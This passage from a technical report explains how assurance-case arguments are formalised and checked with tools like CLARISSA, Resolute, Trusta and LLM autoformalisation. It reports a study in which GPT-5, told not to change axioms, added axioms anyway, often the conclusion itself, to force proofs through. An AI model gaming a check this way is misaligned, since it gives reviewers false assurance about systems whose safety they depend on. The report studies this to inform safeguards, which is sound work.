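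Only the person who derives the questions needs to know logic, and they have to derive them only once. Reviewers can go on using diagrams and checklists, as many practitioners already do. But they have to answer the questions again for every version of the case, and a "yes" is only as reliable as the reviewer who gives it. This approach suits an assessor who sees many cases from different companies and can't ask all of them to change how they write them.

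### CLARISSA's labels

CLARISSA is a method and a set of tools that Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and several universities developed with money from DARPA. It starts from an Assurance 2.0 case in English. The team considered fully formal notation impractical for the varied text of an assurance case, so authors add only three labels to each claim. "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes:

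- object: `arducopter_software`
- property: `fit_for_purpose`
- environment: `arducopterEnv`

ArduCopter is open-source autopilot software for drones, and the team's case covered surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. Authors normally enter the labels by hand, although a language model can suggest some.

When a claim has several objects or properties, the author also has to say how they combine. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lists the options, which the table applies to objects X and Y and properties P and Q.

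| Setting | What the software records |
|---|---|
| The objects have every property jointly | `P(X,Y)` and `Q(X,Y)` |
| Every object separately has every property | `P(X)`, `Q(X)`, `P(Y)` and `Q(Y)` |
| Each object has a property of its own | `P(X)` and `Q(Y)` |

The choice can change what the claim means. Suppose X is the high-level requirements, Y is the low-level requirements, and P is "consistent". Under the first setting, the claim means that the two sets of requirements agree with each other. Under the second, it means that neither set contradicts itself, which could be true even if the two sets conflicted. An author who picks the wrong setting gives the solver a different claim from the one readers see in English.

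### Translation into answer set programming

An extension to ASCE then translates the labelled case into answer set programming, a language in which people write facts and "if" rules much like those in the Prolog program about Desert Bank.

| In the assurance case | In the program |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | A query, asking whether the solver can prove it |
| Subclaim or side-claim | A predicate |
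| Step from subclaims to the claim above | A rule |
| Evidence | A fact |
| Defeater | A condition that can block a claim |

Without its identifiers and descriptions, the rule for ArduCopter's top-level claim is roughly:

```
fit_for_purpose(software, env) :-
    has_overarching_properties(software, env),
    means_of_compliance(overarching_properties, env).
```

It means that the software is fit for purpose if it has the three "overarching properties" and if these properties are a suitable way to show compliance. The second condition is the side-claim. The properties are: the developers specified the right behaviour, the software implements that behaviour correctly, and the software has no unacceptable effects.

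Answer set programming has two kinds of "not". `-complete(security_assessment)` requires a proof that the assessment is incomplete, while `not complete(security_assessment)` only requires that the solver fail to prove it complete. The second kind can be used to detect that something is missing, and it makes the logic non-monotonic. Bloomfield and Rushby, of the CLARISSA team, rejected non-monotonic logics for the argument itself, but CLARISSA uses one to track which claims are unsupported or disputed.

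The solver, s(CASP), starts from the query and works down through the relevant rules. If the query succeeds, the solver returns a tree of reasons readable in a web browser. If the query fails, the user runs its negation to find out why.

The translation derives each rule from a link that somebody drew in the diagram, so s(CASP) treats every link as a good inference. If an engineer drew "the casing is blue" beneath "the software is fit for purpose", the program would contain a rule inferring the second claim from the first. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that validity here "simply reduces to a structural check". The check requires the argument to form a connected diagram with one top claim, and every branch to end in evidence or an assumption. Reviewers have to decide whether each link makes sense.

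### Doubts, conflicts and gaps

Much of CLARISSA's value therefore depends on other checks. One looks for unresolved defeaters. In Assurance 2.0 a justification is "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, and s(CASP) tests whether the recorded doubts have answers. The basic rule is that a claim holds if its subclaims and side-claims hold and any defeater is false. Applied to the 7-day claim, it gives these results:

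| Doubts on record | Status of the 7-day claim |
|---|---|
| None, or the team has refuted them all | True |
| Somebody has asked about handovers, but nobody has investigated | Unsupported |
| The team has confirmed that a handover takes a day | Unsupported |
| The team has proved that taking the system offline takes more than 7 days | False |

A confirmed handover leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, because another activity might finish early. In the last row, however, the defeater is the exact negation of the claim, and a second rule for these "exact defeaters" makes the claim false. A defeater can itself have a defeater. If the company shows that an on-call team now takes over immediately, this refutes the doubt about the handover and restores the original claim. The tool keeps both objections on record for later readers.

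The other checks need rules that people write for the field or the system. The table gives examples from the project.

| Check | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Nothing can both have no vulnerabilities and have residual security risks |
| Adequacy | A claim of conformance to DO-178C requirements testing needs three properties: the tests cover the requirements, the tests passed, and they exercised the structure of the code |
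| Completeness | Every assessment in the case must be finished |
| Compatible templates | A case may not combine requirements testing for level C with code coverage for level A |

The solver has no information about what the words mean beyond these rules. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)*, show this with a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. If one claim credits Tim with good driving habits and another with bad ones, s(CASP) detects no conflict until somebody adds a rule that one is the negation of the other. Whoever writes that rule has already thought of the conflict, but the solver can then check for it throughout the case, even one with hundreds of claims, and in every later version.

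Yuan and colleagues proposed similar rules in 2016 for catching common fallacies. They based a small set of predicates on the European whole-airspace study, in which Greenwell's reviewers had found fallacious composition. Their rule looks for arguments of the form "part 1 is safe and part 2 is safe, so the system is safe" and checks for a premise about how the parts interact. Their example is a premise that the parts do not interact. This would be false for airspace regions, because their controllers hand aircraft over to one another, but adding it would still satisfy the rule. Such a program can prompt people to consider interactions, but they have to check the answer themselves.

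### What CLARISSA found in the ArduCopter case

For the adequacy check, the team wrote a rule requiring the software to have all three overarching properties. In a demonstration, s(CASP) traced a failure to the ArduCopter software lacking `is_innocuous`, the property of having no unacceptable effects. The completeness check looked for any assessment without the property `process_complete` and reported the security assessment.

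A person then has to find out whether such a report means that the security assessment is unfinished or that the author of the case forgot to enter the label after the assessors finished. Entering `process_complete` too early is a more dangerous mistake, because it makes the warning disappear.

The team also recorded defeaters throughout the case. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, most concerned weak justifications or claims that needed more evidence. People raise such doubts when they read a case closely, and no consistency rule would detect them.

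It is hard to say how well the method works. The 2023 paper on s(CASP) describes preliminary results as promising. The 2024 paper reports "positive feedback" from people who wrote and evaluated avionics and nuclear cases, and refers readers to the project's final report for details. Neither paper gives the number of errors found, the number of false alarms, or the time people spent entering labels and writing rules, and neither compares the tool with manual review. Murugesan and colleagues also had to make the solver's search more efficient because of concerns about larger cases, so Rushby's hope that checking would scale easily remains untested here.

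Formalisation is probably most useful for software that changes every week. Varadarajan and colleagues staged an update that added log4j, a library with a known security flaw, to a program. Other tools detected the changed files and reran the security analysis, which no longer supported one of the claims. CLARISSA then created a defeater and attached it to that claim, so nobody had to remember which part of the case depended on the analysis. For a plant that changes once a decade, the labels and rules might take more work than they ever save.

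### A formal outer argument

In the method of Haley and colleagues, only the outer argument is in logic. With invented names for the predicates, a simple outer argument for their example about human resources credentials would be:

```
FORALL p: sees_data(p) IMPLIES has_credentials(p)
FORALL p: has_credentials(p) IMPLIES hr_member(p)
```

It follows that only members of the department see the data. A proof checker can confirm this. It would reject the argument if somebody had written the second premise backwards, as "every member has credentials", which is an easy mistake to make in English.

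The inner arguments cover what the checker can't verify. For example, the second premise is false if an employee moves to another department but keeps her old credentials. The inner argument therefore has to cover how administrators cancel credentials, and reviewers have to decide whether it is convincing. This gives reviewers more to work with than Rushby's `good_doc`, which records that somebody accepted a document but not which objections they considered.

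Formalising the outer argument contributes more when that argument is long and complicated. In Google DeepMind's case about scheming, a reader could see at once that the conclusion followed from the two main premises, and almost all of the reviewers' objections would have been about the inner arguments. A formal outer argument is more promising for access rules with many exceptions, where people easily lose track of "every" and "only" and each change to the rules could open a gap.

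### Arguments generated from a system model

Engineers who already have a precise model of a system can generate parts of its argument from that model. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) did this for drones in *Resolute*, using models in AADL, a language for describing a system's hardware, software and connections. Users of their tool, also called Resolute, write general rules for justifying claims, and the tool applies them to the model to build the argument.

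One of their claims is that other processes cannot alter a given process's memory, and they give two rules for establishing it. The claim holds if the process runs on the seL4 kernel, which protects memory itself. It also holds if every process that shares the same physical memory is known to be memory-safe. If four processes share the memory, the second rule produces four subclaims, and adding a fifth process to the model would automatically add another.

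Resolute does not treat a failed proof as proof of the opposite. If neither rule applies, the tool has not shown that the memory is protected, but it cannot conclude that the memory is unprotected. To prove that it is, the user would have to write a separate claim with its own rules. This is stricter than the second kind of "not" in CLARISSA, which treats a missing fact as a reason to raise an alarm.

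The main example concerns a drone that should take orders only from its ground station. Messages from the station pass through a component called Decrypt, and Resolute has to show that the motor controller receives no commands that avoid it. The rules work backwards from the motor controller:

1. Find every connection that leads into the component.
2. Accept a connection if it carries only sensor data.
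3. Otherwise, check that nothing can alter the messages on the connection and look at the component that sends them.
4. If the sender is Decrypt, accept the connection. If it is some other component, repeat the procedure for that component.

This produced a complete argument for a simplified model of the drone. Gacek and colleagues then applied the same rules to a model with a safety controller that could send commands without going through Decrypt. The proof failed, and Resolute marked where in the argument this happened. An engineer can click on a failed claim to reach the relevant part of the model. If the assurance case had been a separate document in English, its claim that the drone accepted commands only from its ground station would have been wrong until somebody revised it.

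The team later moved the argument to the full model, which had seven times as many software components, and had to change very few rules. The biggest change was needed because data in the real drone flows in loops. If two components receive messages from each other, the procedure above never ends. The new rules collected every component that a message could reach before passing through Decrypt, and checked that none of them had access to the motor controller.

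Gacek and colleagues say that Resolute can't check whether its rules are sound. A user could write a rule that any component with a short name is secure, and the tool would build an argument on it, so experts still have to review the rules. They also have to decide whether the real drone matches the model. The team was working on tools that would use the same model to generate configuration data and the code that connects components, which would reduce the risk of a mismatch. But part of the argument is that only the ground station can send messages that pass Decrypt, and the model won't change if somebody steals the station's key.

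## Using language models to translate the argument

Few teams have a system model precise enough for Resolute, but every team with an assurance case has its English text. A language model could translate that text into logic, a task that researchers call autoformalisation. The usual procedure combines the model with a solver:

1. The model chooses a vocabulary of names and predicates and writes down what each one means.
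2. It turns each claim and side-claim into a formula that uses this vocabulary.
3. A program checks the grammar of the formulas. If a bracket is missing, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
4. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises.
5. If it doesn't, the model or a person revises the formulas or the argument.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two steps as separate tasks, because a formula can express only what its vocabulary covers. A model could translate "every student passed some exam", one of the paper's examples, with a single predicate, `passed_some_exam(x)`. That is correct, but if the next sentence is about the chemistry exam, the vocabulary has no term for it. In a safety case, `tested(sensor)` would work until a later claim depended on the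 date of the test. The model therefore needs a vocabulary that suits the whole case before it translates the first claim.

### A mistranslation that hides a bad argument

Suppose a safety case contains this short argument:

- Evidence: the relief valve works.
- Side-claim: the tank is protected from overpressure only if the relief valve works.
- Claim: the tank is protected from overpressure.

The claim doesn't follow. The valve might work perfectly but be too small to release the gas in time. A faithful translation, meaning one that keeps the meaning of the English, would have these premises:

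```
valve_works
protected IMPLIES valve_works
```

A solver would return a counterexample in which `valve_works` is true and `protected` is false. But suppose the model overlooks the word "only" and writes:

```
valve_works
valve_works IMPLIES protected
```

Now `protected` follows, and the solver accepts the argument. The English argument affirms the consequent, a fallacy that a proof checker would catch, but the translation removed it before the check began.

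Sending the solver's result back to the model could make it more likely to reverse the side-claim, since that is the easiest way to make the proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports a cruder version of this. In one experiment, a model translated a problem into axioms for the proof assistant Lean and was then told to prove the conclusion without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway 107 times in 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was simply the conclusion. Many problems led to an added axiom in some runs but not in others, and the runs with an added axiom had taken more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), so failed proofs seem to have prompted the additions.

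A program can catch an added axiom by comparing the two files, but it can't detect a side-claim that was reversed during the first translation. It would be safer to return only grammatical errors to the model and have people review every inference that fails.

### Trusta and the warehouse vehicle

*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes a desktop program of the same name that uses language models for two tasks, one of which is splitting a claim into subclaims. ChatGPT-3.5 produced a diagram with 23 subclaims and 13 items of evidence when given only the claim that an automated warehouse vehicle can stop safely when it meets an obstacle. The paper also compares three models with human authors on 57 fragments of assurance cases from seven fields, including pacemakers and aircraft. The average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50 and 80 per cent, and 18 fragments scored 100 per cent.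 However, similarity is a weak test of an argument, because a model that reproduces four of a human author's five subclaims may have missed the most important one.

The model's other task is translation. Trusta's instructions to the model list the permitted symbols, require standard units and give three worked examples. The output must also show which phrase became which symbol. For "the maximum running speed of the trolley is 1 m/s", it should show that "speed of the trolley" became `trolley_speed` and "maximum" became `<=`. A user can then correct one phrase without redoing the whole sentence. Trusta passes each step of the argument to a solver that suits its content, such as Z3 for arithmetic, and displays a counterexample if the step fails.

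The argument about the vehicle shows what such a check can contribute. The vehicle travels at up to 1 metre per second, detects obstacles 3 metres away, reacts within 0.1 seconds and slows down by at least 0.18 metres per second every second. We can work through the worst case by hand:

- During the reaction time the vehicle travels 0.1 metres, which leaves 2.9 metres.
- Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 1 / 0.36, which is about 2.78 metres.

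It stops with about 12 centimetres to spare. With a deceleration of 0.17 instead of 0.18, it would need 2.94 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. A reviewer reading "the brakes meet the requirements" would be unlikely to notice this. Chen and colleagues report that the exercise alerted them to the need for a minimum deceleration, and that Trusta revealed subtle problems in other industrial cases.

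ChatGPT-3.5 produced formulas for 15 of the 20 statements it had to translate for this argument, and most of the formulas were logically right. Those 15 statements, such as "cargo mass is 1kg", were already close to formulas. The five failures included the top-level claim and the claims that the goods will not slide and that the brakes meet the requirements. People had to write formulas for these by hand. They took stopping safely to mean that the vehicle halts before the obstacle and that its load stays in place.

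That choice leaves out other dangers. The premises include a detection distance of 3 metres, so the proof does not cover a person who steps out 1 metre ahead of the vehicle. A newer model would probably produce a formula for all 20 statements, but its formulas would then determine what "safely" means, and a reviewer might not notice that the word could have been defined differently.

The model also used inconsistent names, calling the speed `trolley_speed` in one formula and `rate` in another. A solver treats these as unrelated quantities, so a limit on one does not limit the other. People renamed both to `v`. An error like this usually makes a good argument fail, which wastes time but is less dangerous than letting a bad argument pass.

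### Models that label or review the text

CLARISSA uses open-source language models for a simpler task. They only suggest an object, a property and an environment for each claim, and Murugesan and colleagues describe the current support as "limited". This is easier than writing a formula, but mistakes still matter. If the model labels one claim `secure` and another `free_of_vulnerabilities`, a rule about the first property will not apply to the second, and the solver may miss a conflict between the claims.

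A model can also review the English without translation or proof. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They converted four published GSN cases into structured text and asked each model to review them against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is expressed clearly and completely, and whether it withstands objections. They tried three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

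The instructions included symbols such as `Issue(E, D)`, which stands for a problem with description D in element E. These symbols only gave the reviews a uniform layout, and no solver processed them.

Each model rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The average ratings looked similar, mostly around 3, but the models rarely agreed about particular cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from -0.16 to 0.15.

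Some of the reviews were useful. In the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 found that nothing supported the claim "overinfusion is mitigated". Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same problem, but the diagram used the label G3 for two claims, and Gemini flagged both as unsupported when only one was. All four models missed some duplicate labels, which a few lines of ordinary code would have found every time.

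We can't tell from this study what share of the real problems the models found, because nobody had a complete list of them. Instead, one person rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The best-rated combination was DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, which averaged 1.95 on a scale where 1 is best. By these ratings, the reviews were often helpful to read, but a case with a good review could still be invalid.

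### How faithful the translations are

Recent studies of translation into logic mostly use short texts written for the purpose. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small models translate sentences from three established reasoning tests and a harder one of their own. The table shows their results alongside those of Kim and colleagues.

| Texts | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 303 short problems, each with premises and a conclusion to judge | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | When a model answered "true" or "false", it was right 94–98% of the time |
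| Simple facts and rules from three established tests | Three small models | 66–74% of translations matched the reference |
| Sentences with 7 to 10 predicates each | The same small models | 23% of translations matched the reference |

The first row comes from the experiment in which the models wrote the axioms and the proof together and could also answer "uncertain". Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt by the models to force proofs through in this experiment. Both models usually reported failure when they could not prove what the researchers had asked for, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

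However, the row counts right answers, which can come from wrong translations. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial and the answer was right. In a safety case, the same mistake could turn "the prototype passed its test" into "the product passed its test", and the argument would then lack the step from prototype to product.

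The lower rows measure the translations themselves, but the models were much smaller than the leading ones, which would probably do better. The drop from about 70 per cent to 23 per cent for longer sentences is still a concern, because claims in assurance cases are often long. More than 40 per cent of the translations of the longer sentences were not even grammatical formulas.

Clark and Katz also tested how well models correct their mistakes. They gave a model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 unfaithful translations. It succeeded in 4.8 per cent of cases when told only to try again, and in 22.8 per cent when given a description of the error. Showing it correct formulas raised the rate to 62.6 per cent, but a team translating its own safety case has no correct formulas to show.

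Assurance arguments are harder to translate than any of these texts. The test problems contain all the premises that matter, and most have a definite answer. They don't rely on attached documents or on words like "acceptable", as assurance arguments do. In four of the seven datasets that Brunello and colleagues compare, a language model or a set of rules wrote the English. Policies and technical standards, with their exceptions and cross-references, would be a closer test. Kim and colleagues' problems do resemble assurance arguments in one respect, because the model has to invent its own vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates how good such a vocabulary is.

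### Translating back into English

One safeguard is to translate each formula back into English and compare it with the original text. In one version, a model translates the formula into English and then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This version can't catch the mistake about the relief valve, because the wrong formula becomes "if the valve works, the tank is protected", which a competent model would translate back into the same wrong formula.

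When Clark and Katz tested this method on simple sentences, it rejected only 22 per cent of wrong translations. On longer sentences, it rejected nearly all wrong translations but accepted fewer than 1 per cent of correct ones, presumably because long sentences rarely stayed the same through two more translations.

Comparing the new English with the original is better in principle, but a model might correct the error by writing "only if" because that makes more sense. Fixed rules avoid this. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a rule-based method that turns each part of a formula into a simple sentence. In one example, a formula had lost its reference to a building, so the building was also missing from the English. The method scores how similar the new sentence is to the original. For our tank, "protected if the valve works" and "protected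 only if the valve works" differ by one word, so they might score as almost identical, and a person would have to notice the difference.

### Comparing several translations

A team could have several models each translate the same claim into a formula, then use a solver to look for a case in which one formula is true and another is false. For the two versions of the side-claim, the solver would find the case in which the valve works but the tank is not protected. Without reading either formula, an engineer can then decide whether that case is possible.

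The comparison only works if the translations share a vocabulary. If one model writes `protected(tank)` and another writes `pressure(tank) <= limit`, the solver can't relate them until somebody defines one in terms of the other.

Two correct translations can also disagree because the English is ambiguous. "An operator watches every alarm" might mean that one operator watches all the alarms, or that each alarm has somebody watching it. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. These disagreements are worth investigating because two engineers may also have read the sentence differently.

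Agreement between models is limited evidence that a translation is correct, because models can make the same mistakes. Clark and Katz asked three models to judge whether a given translation was correct, though they did not test voting among translations. On the longer sentences, the best model rejected 49.9 per cent of wrong translations, but a majority vote of all three rejected only 26.8 per cent because the other two accepted almost everything. Larger models also make such mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge, it did not flag that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

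The method that Clark and Katz propose, FOL-Proof, gets its second opinion from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. It works as follows:

1. The grammar produces the possible readings of the sentence.
2. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
3. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them.
4. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If a complete search finds no match, it rejects the translation. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

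On the models' translations, these verdicts agreed with the reference at least 99.7 per cent of the time. When FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in a reasoning problem, the answer was always right. But a single uncertified sentence blocked the whole problem, so the method answered only 25.5, 70.2 and 56.7 per cent of the questions in the three established tests. In an assurance case with hundreds of claims, at least one would almost certainly lack a certificate.

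A certificate also shows only that the formula matches one possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the intended one. FOL-Proof accepted a translation of "some A is not P" that meant "no A is P", because the grammar allows that reading. In the same way, "some alarm is not working" could be translated as "no alarm is working". The method also needs special rules for each field and does not generally recognise synonyms, and both would be obstacles in an assurance case written by several companies.

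### Testing the formulas on known cases

Engineers can also test a formula by checking what follows from it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) does this for mathematical statements and reports that it tests faithfulness better than checking whether a statement is well formed or provable. For the tank, an engineer could describe two situations she knows are possible and use a solver to check whether each is consistent with the side-claim.

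| Situation | Faithful version | Mistranslated version |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is stuck and the tank is not protected | Consistent | Consistent |
| The valve works but is too small, so the tank is not protected | Consistent | Contradiction |

The engineer can find the mistake from the contradiction without reading the formula. She can keep both tests and rerun them whenever someone changes the translation. But if she had thought only of the stuck valve, both versions would have passed. As Clark and Katz point out, such tests cover only the consequences someone chose to examine. An engineer who thinks of an undersized valve may also realise that the original argument is bad, in which case writing the test was more useful than the proof.

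### Human sign-off

The last safeguard is for people to compare every formula with the English and approve it, but the programmers whom Kaufman and Murali tested missed about half of the incorrect assertions, and comments in English did not help much. The explanations that Trusta requests are more specific than such comments because they match each phrase to a symbol. This might make a missing "only" easier to notice, though nobody seems to have tested it.

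Yu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A reviewer who has approved 150 correct formulas in a row may not look closely at the next one. A team could measure this by planting a few mistranslations and counting how many its reviewers catch.

### Two hundred statements

Even very accurate translation can leave errors in a large case. Suppose a model translates each statement correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it translates 200 statements without error is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. On average, two of the 200 formulas will be wrong. For 500 statements, the chance of no errors is less than 1 per cent.

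If people reviewed the 200 formulas and performed like Kaufman and Murali's programmers, they would catch about one of the two errors, which would raise the chance of a fully correct translation to about 36 per cent. They would also reject about 50 correct formulas, which somebody would have to examine again. For a 95 per cent chance that all 200 formulas are right, the error rate after review could be no more than about one in 3,900 statements.

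Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads "only if" once may misread it throughout the case. Such clustering would raise the chance of a perfect translation above 13 per cent for the same average accuracy, but an imperfect translation would contain more errors. Clustered errors may be easier to find, because a reviewer who notices one can search for the phrase that caused it.

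Some translation errors are harmless because they are in formulas that don't affect the conclusion. Others make the proof fail, which prompts somebody to investigate. The dangerous errors make a premise stronger than the original English, as in the relief valve example. None of the studies measures how common these dangerous errors are in assurance arguments.

### Which barriers this lowers

Machine translation helps most with writing formulas. A model could give domain experts, such as those in the Kanagawa project, a first draft to work from. Retranslating a claim after a change would take seconds, although the team would have to make the model keep the old vocabulary. Together with machine-written proofs, machine translation could greatly reduce the labour of trying formalisation on a real project, including in the experiments that Graydon and Rushby wanted.

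Using a language model to translate the argument would not make the formulas easier to read or the axioms easier to judge, and it could make review harder. When an engineer writes an axiom, a reviewer can ask her what she meant. A model can produce formulas much faster than anyone can compare them with the English.

The team might also miss gaps and unclear claims that it would have noticed when translating by hand. Rushby stopped at Holloway's poorly connected paragraph about software, but a language model might have supplied a plausible connection and carried on. Trusta's failure to translate "the trolley can stop safely" was useful because people then had to decide what the claim meant.

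These weaknesses matter less if the team uses the translation only to look for problems. When the solver reports a gap, an engineer can check the English to see whether the gap is real, and a mistranslation then wastes only the time she spends checking. But the team learns very little from the solver accepting the argument until somebody has checked the formulas.
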